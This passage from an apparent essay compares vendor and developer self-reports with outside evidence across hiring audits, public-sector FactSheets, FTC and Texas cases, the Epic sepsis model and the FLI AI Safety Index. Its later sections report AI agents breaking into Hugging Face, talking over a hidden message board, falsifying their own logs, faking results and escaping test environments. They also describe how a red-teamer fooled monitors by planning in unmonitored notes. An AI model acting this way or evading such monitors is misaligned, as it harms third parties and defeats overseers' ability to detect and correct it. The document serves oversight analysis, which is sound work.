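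If all 17 problems were real and included the one the agency found, the agency caught about 6% of them. But they are only potential violations, and the agency has declined to investigate them fully. Several may concern the same company, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The comptroller's staff may also have been stricter because they were looking for the agency's mistakes. Still, even if half of the 17 were not violations, the agency would have missed most of the rest.

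These 32 companies were also easy to check because they had posted audits, which put them on lists from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. For employers that posted nothing, the agency relied mainly on complaints. The comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

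The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that non-compliance is rare if most complaints never reach the agency. The agency has agreed to consult technical experts and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has more staff, a research division and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. All three accounts come from firms that advise employers and may benefit if employers fear enforcement, but the two that describe the comptroller's audit agree on the main figures.

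### What a good audit result can hide

An audit can also follow the rules and still miss discrimination. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for posted audits up to November 2024 and found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and the researchers showed that the tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once these applicants were included.

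Suppose an audit shows that a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women applied without stating their sex and the tool rejected them all, it actually selected 42 of 120 women, or 35%, and the true ratio is 0.70. This is a worst case, and the ratio would barely change if the tool had treated these women like the others. A buyer who sees only the 0.84 can't tell which happened.

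Bias audits can also miss discrimination when they average results across jobs. A tool that favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs may look balanced when the auditor combines the results. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, describes a Stanford study that found hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. An employer using such a tool could honestly tell an investor that the tool had passed an independent audit.

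### Empty answers to public buyers

Local Law 144 applies to deployers, but vendors have left similar gaps in their answers. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has AI vendors fill in a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets on how much they revealed and interviewed 19 people from vendors and government agencies.

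The vendors were good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. But 22 got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". The form also has a question about current performance levels, but 21 FactSheets gave no results. Of these, 18 mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. The numbers other vendors gave were often hard to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", with no description of the test. One vendor answered the performance question with the time its product saved in writing reports.

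The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treated them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Vendors also worried that competitors would read their answers in the registry or get them through public records requests. Other vendors couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model and knew little about its training data. The coalition mostly checks whether the forms are complete, so it accepts vague answers.

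A vendor that builds on another company's model can reasonably leave the training data question blank because it can't see inside that model, but that is a much weaker reason for giving no performance results. The vendor of a hospital dosing tool may not know what data the model's developer used, but it can still test how often its own product recommends a dangerous dose.

Some vendors may be more open in private. One government employee described a vendor that gave an imperfect but useful answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect the agency to use the answer against it. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using FactSheets to start a conversation and advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the forms alone.

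### Workado's 98%

A precise answer can be more misleading than an empty one. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than chance.

Workado's claim of 98% accuracy covered "all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). But the complaint, as quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, alleges that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. It also alleges that Workado had not built, trained or fine-tuned the model, and had never tested whether it was as accurate on the marketing copy and other plain text that customers typically submitted. The 98% figure may have been accurate for academic writing.

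Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bans the company from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. A buyer whose questionnaire asked about accuracy would have been told "98%". Asking who ran the test, and on what kind of text, would have been much more useful, because on the FTC's account Workado had no good answer.

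### Pieces Technologies' one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement generated by the AI. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

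The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and called its error rate figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces stands by its rate and that the 2024 settlement involved no payment. Pieces also told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement. The state does not appear to have published a measured error rate, so people outside the company cannot tell whether its figures were wrong, or by how much.

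It's also unclear what the rate meant. Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so one severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors. If the rate was per sentence and each summary had 20 sentences, there would be about 1,080. The count also depends on who decides which errors are severe. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* reports that the settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what its figures mean or have a third party substantiate them.

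A hospital that received this figure in a questionnaire could have checked whether it was plausible. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100,000 outputs contains a severe error, a vendor would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none. At five minutes per output, this would take clinicians 25,000 hours. The vendor might use software instead, but the hospital would then need to know how many errors the software misses.

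### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside tests later found that it often performed poorly. The best known of these was published in 2021.

These tests usually measure the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. One possible reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the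 model may partly have been detecting their suspicion.

Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give a Microsoft Teams meeting with Epic as their source for these figures. They tested the new version on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems, setting the alert threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

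| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Epic's figures were fairly accurate this time, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. But between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that asked Epic for the model's AUROC would have received an accurate number but still not known how many false alarms to expect. It would also have needed to set its own threshold, since a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory.

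The test also left out some patients who already had sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's early scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there instead of 60%. Doctors may have recognised many of these patients without help, but a buyer would want to know about the exclusion.

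Hospitals don't always change the tools they use when better evidence appears. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations were using the second version of its sepsis model and more than 100 were still using the first. The work of switching may have put some off, since all four health systems in the study first tuned the new version on their own patients' data. A questionnaire that asked only whether a hospital used "the Epic sepsis model" would not show which version it used.

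### How common are false answers?

These cases show that companies sometimes give false, empty or misleading answers about AI, but not how often. The FTC and the Texas attorney general chose companies they suspected, and researchers had good reason to test a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals were using. Regulators don't announce when a vendor's accuracy claim turns out to be correct. The cases also leave out companies that gave false answers and were never caught, as do the studies of investment fraud.

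The FactSheet and Cornell studies report rates of missing information but not of false statements. Neither sample is typical, because the FactSheets came from vendors that wanted to sell to the coalition's members, and most of the employers in the Cornell study had hired Cornell graduates.

Kuehnert and colleagues also did not check whether the vendors' answers were true or track which products later caused harm. Their scores therefore can't show whether an uninformative FactSheet is a warning sign. A careful vendor might leave the performance question blank because it has no figure it trusts, and its FactSheet would then look less informative than one that claimed "98% accurate".

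Following the 39 vendors for a year would probably not settle this. If 5% of them had a serious incident, that would be about two incidents, too few to compare vendors that gave good answers with those that gave bad ones. Hundreds of vendors have now used the FactSheet, so a larger study is possible, but only if governments record what goes wrong with the products they bought.

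## What did AI developers' survey answers reveal and miss?

The largest AI developers also answer questionnaires about themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine of them, partly on their replies to a survey. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, publishes the index about twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, it sent out the survey on April 20 and stopped collecting evidence on June 3. A few weeks later OpenAI, which had answered the survey, had a serious incident, so outsiders can compare its answers with what went wrong.

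Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for the previous edition. The institute counts 35 questions, while the published form lists 34. Sixteen of those 34 are about whistleblowing, and only three are about models that companies use internally. Companies can skip any question.

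### How answers become grades

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 narrow topics, called indicators, in six domains. One indicator is whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own publications, and the rest from the survey, news reports and outside tests. The staff arrange the evidence in grading sheets and send them to a panel of seven outside experts.

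Each expert grades some of the domains, giving every company one letter grade in each, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. For example, if three experts gave a company a B−, a C+ and a C in one domain, its score there would be (2.7 + 2.3 + 2.0) / 3, or about 2.3.

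These are the results for the companies that answered the survey:

| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Developers' accounts of how they test models | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | Benchmark scores, incidents, some policies | B− | C | C | D− | C− |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written plans | B− | C+ | C | C− | D− |
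| Existential safety | 4 | Plans, research, internal monitoring | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and record | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosures and public positions | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall | 37 | | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | D− (0.88) |

OpenAI's overall grade is a C+ in one passage of the index but a C in the results table. The C fits the grading scale better, since a C+ starts at 2.3.

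All four companies that didn't answer scored lower than all five that did. Alibaba Cloud got 0.87 (D−), while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) all got an F. Answering may explain part of the gap, because taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If the experts had weighted those ten equally, going from an F to an A on this indicator would have added 4 / 10 / 6, or about 0.07 points, to a company's overall score. That is far too little to explain Anthropic's lead, but more than enough to put Z.ai ahead of Alibaba Cloud. The experts chose their own weights, so nobody outside the panel can calculate the actual effect.

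A company that answers the survey also gives the experts more practices to credit. Z.ai has published no plan for monitoring its models inside the company, so the grading sheet on that topic relies entirely on Z.ai's survey answers. Companies with better practices may also be more willing to describe them, and the grades can't separate these explanations.

The biggest weakness of this method is that nobody regularly checks the companies' answers. The Future of Life Institute publishes them, but says it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

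Some survey answers were also reported incorrectly. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet on safety commitments lists implementation as "in progress". On another question, the published appendix appears to repeat Google DeepMind's answer in OpenAI's column, since the text there is about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts received the survey results along with the grading sheets, so they could have caught the first error. These mistakes are small, but they occurred in a survey with only five respondents, and a bank or hospital may have to process hundreds of forms.

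### Disclosure or safety?

The information sharing domain mostly measures disclosure rather than the quality of a company's practices, and a company can be open about bad practices or secretive about good ones. Companies get credit for filing a report under the G7's Hiroshima framework, although nobody verifies the report's contents, so one unchecked questionnaire can improve a company's result on another. The domain also covers policy positions, including whether a company endorsed an open letter the institute organised to call for a ban on developing superintelligence. A developer with excellent controls could reasonably decline to sign it.

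The current harms domain comes closest to measuring safety, because outsiders ran many of the tests. Companies' results don't always match their openness. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that mainly tests how models handle harmful requests, Alibaba Cloud's model scored highest of the eight with results (0.98 out of 1). On a related Stanford benchmark based on regulations and company policies, Z.ai's model scored highest (0.94). Yet both companies got an F for risk assessment, where the experts rely on what developers publish or report about their testing.

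The experts may still have been right, because a model can refuse harmful requests on a benchmark and be dangerous in other ways. Z.ai releases its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so users can retrain it to remove the refusals. The experts treated a good benchmark score as "basic functionality". They gave xAI an F for current harms even though its model matched Google's on HELM Safety (0.87). The grade followed reports that people had used xAI's chatbot to make sexualised images, including of minors, which a company would probably not volunteer in a survey answer.

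The Foundation Model Transparency Index more clearly measures disclosure. Researchers led by a Stanford centre score developers on 100 indicators of what they reveal about their models, including the training data, the computing power and how people use the models. A developer can earn a point for publishing a test result whether it is good or bad. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when the researchers began asking developers to report on themselves. Practices are unlikely to have improved that much in seven months. In the December 2025 edition, which had revised indicators, the average fell to about 40, while IBM scored 95. A buyer can conclude that IBM discloses a lot about its model, but not that the model is safer than average.

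SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how the companies will handle severe risks. Its ratings cover how a company identifies risks, what level of risk would trigger action, what the company would do and who would be in charge. The ratings go beyond disclosure, because a company that publishes a vague framework can still get a poor rating. But they assess plans, and a good plan makes a model safer only if staff follow it.

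The Future of Life Institute's experts grade its safety frameworks domain, but the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence. Agreement between the two ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

Ratings of written plans are most reliable when they assess what a company has promised. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in some circumstances. In a later version, it said its response "may involve" doing so, and the April 2026 version has no such commitment. Anyone can see these changes by reading the three documents, but they would need evidence from inside the company to learn whether it would ever have paused deployment or development.

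### What the companies admitted

The survey revealed some unflattering facts. OpenAI answered that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if tests found that a model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for unacceptable risk. The index then recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside safety tests before releasing its model, and the institute found no public mention of such tests for Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. All three companies got an F for risk assessment.

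The experts therefore treated silence about as harshly as an admission, in line with Grossman's theory of disclosure. But they can't tell a company that does no outside testing from one that does it without disclosing it. A buyer deciding whether to request more information would treat those two companies differently.

Google DeepMind's answer about its latest model shows why it is useful to read companies' comments as well as the options they tick. The institute asked whether companies had released the same version of the model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option saying that it had changed the model further but had described all the changes in its documentation. It then added that Gemini 3.1 Pro had "very minor fine-tuning changes" that the model card summary did not mention. It said that it gave more detail in full reports, such as the one for the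 earlier Gemini 3.0 Pro, which it considered its last new flagship.

The changes may well have been harmless, but the comment partly contradicts the box. Software that counted only the boxes would have recorded full disclosure. A hospital has the same problem if the vendor of its dosing tool decides for itself what counts as a new version and considers an update too small to report.

Answers about emergencies varied in how easily anyone could check them. Z.ai ticked all five measures on the list, including a live emergency drill within the past year and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. The index credits the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", apparently because of those ticks. OpenAI described its procedures instead of ticking boxes, and gave the example of withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because the model had become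 too flattering. Users saw that withdrawal, so it is better evidence than a ticked box, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI could handle every emergency.

Outside reporting sometimes changed how the experts read an answer. Meta keeps its full whistleblowing policy private but gave details in the survey, and the experts found them reasonable. They still marked the company down because news reports showed it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars a person from criticising the company.

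### An answer that left out the evaluations

The survey's three questions about internal deployment covered when outside tests take place, what level of safety testing a company requires and which safeguards it uses. The table combines the companies' answers and published information, as the institute recorded them for its experts.

| Company | When outside tests finished | Internal monitoring and safeguards |
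|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After broad internal deployment | Monitors "all standard internal coding agent deployments" |
| Meta | Before broad internal deployment | Will regularly assess catastrophic risks from internal use |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Safeguards depend on the product, type of harm and use |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Will add safeguards if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable |
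| Z.ai | No outside tests | Keeps logs for at least 30 days, analyses all internal interactions and monitors outputs live |

OpenAI's answer about monitoring was one of the most detailed. The company said that an AI model reviewed the full record of each coding agent's work, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. The monitor alerted the company to actions that might go against the user's wishes or break internal security rules. Most readers would have found this answer reassuring and much more informative than Anthropic's.

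During internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had already invested heavily in monitoring, but "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

The survey answer could still be accurate, because standard coding deployments include an agent that helps an OpenAI engineer write software but not one taking a test of its hacking ability. Likewise, the dosing tool's vendor could truthfully say that it monitors every recommendation nurses receive, even while nobody monitors a test version connected to the same hospital network.

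The survey's wording made the omission more likely. The form defines two levels of internal use. "Broad deployment" means that many teams have access to a model for normal work, and "development access" means that only the teams testing or developing it do. All three questions are about broad deployment, so the institute didn't ask about development access, the category that includes internal evaluations. OpenAI could still have disclosed the gap without being asked.

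Other parts of the survey also focused on released models. Its questions about outside testing concerned each company's most capable public model, and the risk assessment domain covers current flagship models. The main model behind the incident was for internal research only, so a company could have answered every question about its flagship perfectly without mentioning that model.

The answer may not have been accurate in every detail. In the survey, OpenAI said the monitoring covered "all standard" coding agent deployments, but in August it described the coverage before the incident as "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". If any of the remaining usage was standard, the survey answer overstated the coverage. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, because OpenAI hasn't said what "standard" excludes. A qualifier like this is a reason to ask what it leaves out.

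The gap seems to have mattered, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, since it is for the system in use in August, and OpenAI had by then used its investigation to get better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Even so, the company has little reason to exaggerate how easily it could have prevented its own failure.

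Some people at OpenAI knew more than its survey answers showed. OpenAI says an internal team saw signs of trouble in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't realize how significant those signs were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had failed to act on several such signs. In one survey answer, OpenAI mentions something it published in early May, so it finished the form that month at the earliest. It may have submitted the form before the team noticed the signs. Even if it submitted the form later, the person writing the answers may not have known about them, since the news hadn't reached everyone responsible for security. There is no evidence that OpenAI hid the signs from the institute.

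### What the reviewers noticed

The survey did uncover a related weakness. OpenAI admitted that outside testers finished their work only after many of its own staff were already using the model. The index criticises this and recommends that the company evaluate the risks of internal deployment "before broad internal use rather than after". It also describes neglect of internal risks as an almost industry-wide problem. The experts had this information in early June, more than a month before the break-in.

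OpenAI also raised the subject itself, writing in the survey that strong hacking ability could make some internal risks more likely, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's control. It added that it was "accelerating work" on evaluations, safeguards and procedures for internal use. A careful reader could have inferred that the existing safeguards weren't yet good enough for future models. That warning was more useful than anything in the description of the monitoring system.

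However, the experts had identified the right part of the company's work but not the particular weakness, and the index's recommendation alone would not have fixed it. The agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations, so more evaluations before internal use could have created more opportunities for the same failure, unless OpenAI also monitored them.

The grades were less helpful than the comments. The index describes OpenAI as the leader in risk assessment because it tests for a broad range of risks and works with various outside testers. But OpenAI received a C+ in the results table, a weak grade that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received. On the institute's scale, a C in this domain means partial assessments with serious harms "mostly controlled". An investor who looked only at the ranking would have seen OpenAI in first place and nothing about unmonitored evaluations.

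OpenAI's internal monitoring counted towards a different domain, existential safety, where the company got a D+. The institute doesn't publish grades for individual indicators, so readers can't tell whether the monitoring answer raised that grade. An investor would learn more about internal safeguards from the grading sheet than from either letter grade.

The survey may also have penalised candour. OpenAI was publicly criticised for what it admitted about the timing of its outside tests, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the timing unspecified and avoided that criticism. The index calls OpenAI the only company to disclose the timing, although its own grading sheet shows that Meta had said its outside tests came before broad internal use. If Meta's answer was true, the summary failed to credit it for a good practice. Companies that notice this may conclude that it's safer to leave such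 questions blank.

### How much can one incident show?

One case proves that a detailed and possibly accurate answer can leave out the place where a serious failure later happens, but it can't show how often this happens. I chose this answer because of the incident, and anyone who searches 34 answers after a failure will probably find one that looks incomplete. The other four respondents may have had similar gaps without an incident, or they may have monitored everything.

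OpenAI's first place in risk assessment is also only weak evidence against the index, because a completely random ranking would still put the company that had the incident first one time in nine. A company that builds more capable models and tests their hacking skills more often has more chances for an evaluation to go wrong. Mistral may have had fewer such chances, so its lack of a similar known incident doesn't show that its F was a mistake.

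The public learned about this failure partly because it affected another company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on July 21, after tracing the activity to its agents. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, outsiders might never have heard of it. Counts of known incidents can therefore miss failures that stay inside one company, just as counts of known fraud can miss fraud that nobody uncovers.

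Even the statement that the monitors weren't running comes from OpenAI. It is more credible than most self-reports because it makes the company look worse. OpenAI also says that the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its understanding of the incident. Outside researchers, including the evaluator METR, published a separate inquiry into the agents' behaviour.

A proper test of the index would compare many companies' grades with their later incidents. But the index has had only four editions, each covering at most nine companies, which makes at most 36 overall grades, many for the same companies. Dimmock and Gerken, by contrast, had almost 54,000 firm-years of data and a regulator's record of fraud. With so few AI developers, checking individual answers would probably be more productive, for instance by comparing a company's list of monitored systems with a full list of the places where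 its agents run.

OpenAI has since begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The survey's current questions about internal deployment would not reveal this improvement either, because they still cover only broad deployment.

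## What do outside testers find that written answers cannot show?

On July 17, 2026, the day after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. If an insurer had asked on July 17 whether OpenAI's agents had recently attacked anyone, the person filling in the form would probably have answered "no" in good faith.

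### Concealed and unknown weaknesses

A weakness is concealed if someone at the company knows about it but the company leaves it out of its answer, and unknown if nobody at the company has noticed it. If the dosing vendor has seen its tool recommend adult doses for children and doesn't mention it, the weakness is concealed. If the tool does this only when a nurse leaves the weight field blank, and nobody has tried that, the weakness is unknown. In some cases in between, one team knows but the person answering the questionnaire doesn't, as may have happened with the early signs of trouble at OpenAI.

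Most of the serious weaknesses at hedge funds were concealed. Someone at the firm knew the truth, and an investigator could often find it in the records of an outsider, such as a custodian, a court or a bank. Even when a manager didn't know how the fund's payment controls worked, the administrator could look it up.

An unknown weakness in an AI system may not be on record anywhere. A model's behaviour comes out of training rather than being written line by line, and developers discover much of it by running the model. Comparing the vendor's answer with another document won't reveal the weakness if that document's author didn't know about it either. To find it, someone has to run the system or read through what it did.

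Penalties for false answers don't solve this problem, because they only give companies a reason to state what they already know. California's SB 53 also makes an exception for reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Harsher penalties could discourage companies from running tests that might go badly. Requiring companies to test their systems, or to let someone else test them, would do more.

### What METR found at four companies

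In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published its first Frontier Risk Report, on the agents that AI companies use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how their staff used the models.

METR was looking for the potential for a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that:

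- The companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.
- Sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence about motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these included escapes from test environments, faked results and attempts to cover tracks. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

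METR did not discover all of this itself. For each part of its assessment, it combined its own tests with information from the companies:

| Question | What METR tested or observed | What the companies supplied |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agents do? | Results on benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges | How staff use agents internally |
| Would they try something harmful? | Cheating during METR's own tests | Incidents reported privately; results of the companies' own red-teaming |
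| Would anyone stop them? | Experiments on misleading reasoning; an attempt to get past Anthropic's monitors | How the monitoring works; statements about how they trained their models |

The companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. If a company had done so, the reasoning might read well without reflecting what the model was doing, and anyone monitoring it would trust it too much. METR ran experiments that bear on this, but it had to take the companies' word for what happened during training, so even the most thorough outside assessment of these companies depended partly on self-attestation.

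The count of 44 incidents is similarly limited, because METR could include only those that the companies had published or chosen to share, or that happened in its own tests. METR's summary also gives its conclusions for the four companies together, so it is little help to a buyer choosing among them.

A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Anthropic could truthfully have answered yes to a questionnaire asking whether it monitored its agents for severe misbehaviour, but that answer would not have shown how easily a person could get past the monitors.

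But the test also gave some reassurance. The researcher planned the attempts in private notes, which the monitors did not cover. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had covered those notes. Current models have to work through a hard plan in reasoning that a monitor can read, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for them to plan such attempts undetected. Anthropic could hardly have established either point by describing the monitors in writing.

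METR later ran a similar exercise at OpenAI, which had given a detailed survey answer about its monitoring. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities. By then OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face incident.

That incident fits METR's first two conclusions reasonably well. OpenAI had started the agents itself, so it wasn't a rogue deployment in the full sense, but the agents organised an attack over several days without OpenAI's knowledge. After a monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, OpenAI took about a day to find evidence that its agents were responsible. The Frontier Risk Report had correctly identified the general danger two months earlier, but a buyer who read METR's summary would not have known about the particular gap in OpenAI's monitoring.

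### Six days at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI let two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examine what its agents had done. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were using an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

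Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning and found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked. The agents could already produce the answers, but they thought the scorer would check how they had got each one and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was not running that check. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, had said the agents broke in to steal the answers. A company that believed this might have put its effort into hiding the answers better, which would not have removed the agents' motive.

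Some of the agents had also tampered with the record of their own actions. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out subtler ones. It therefore matters whether a capable agent can access the logs that a vendor gives a buyer. Buyers usually assume that only people could have altered them.

Other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues, who cite an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute was testing agents' cyber skills at the time. Someone writing a questionnaire about those skills would have had no reason to ask about secret communication, but a tester who watches the agents work can notice behaviour that nobody thought to ask about.

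The inquiry fell well short of what METR itself thinks an investigation needs. It had set out those needs in late July, just before the work at OpenAI began:

| What METR said investigators would need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main message board from July 7 to 13 |
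| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, over three visits |

OpenAI set the period in scope as June 26 to July 13, although its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would work.

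The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the terms. It also limited them to 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the version they gave OpenAI privately had more than 100.

Critics argued that an inquiry on these terms should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, could cut the text and would decide whether to invite the same people back after the next incident. Critics also objected to the use of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, since about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that model. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators also warned that using the model could weaken their work. In one case, it summarised an agent's plainly malicious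 act without making clear that it was malicious. But without the model, three people could not have read such long transcripts in six days.

Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged that these concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They nonetheless stand by their substantive conclusions, and they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they said so.

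The testers also credit OpenAI with giving them more than it first offered. The original plan was for two days on site. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. They then expanded and revised the report considerably. If they had published after the first visit, readers would have had a less complete account and might not have known what was missing.

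The critics have a stronger case about the questions that nobody was allowed to investigate than about the published findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) was disappointed by OpenAI's own account of the incident and found the outside one far more revealing. If OpenAI tried to use its power over the text to protect its image, it had little success. But its choice of dates and questions had much the same effect as the narrow wording of the Future of Life Institute's survey. The lack of findings about June or late July does not show that little happened then.

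### Who sets the terms of access?

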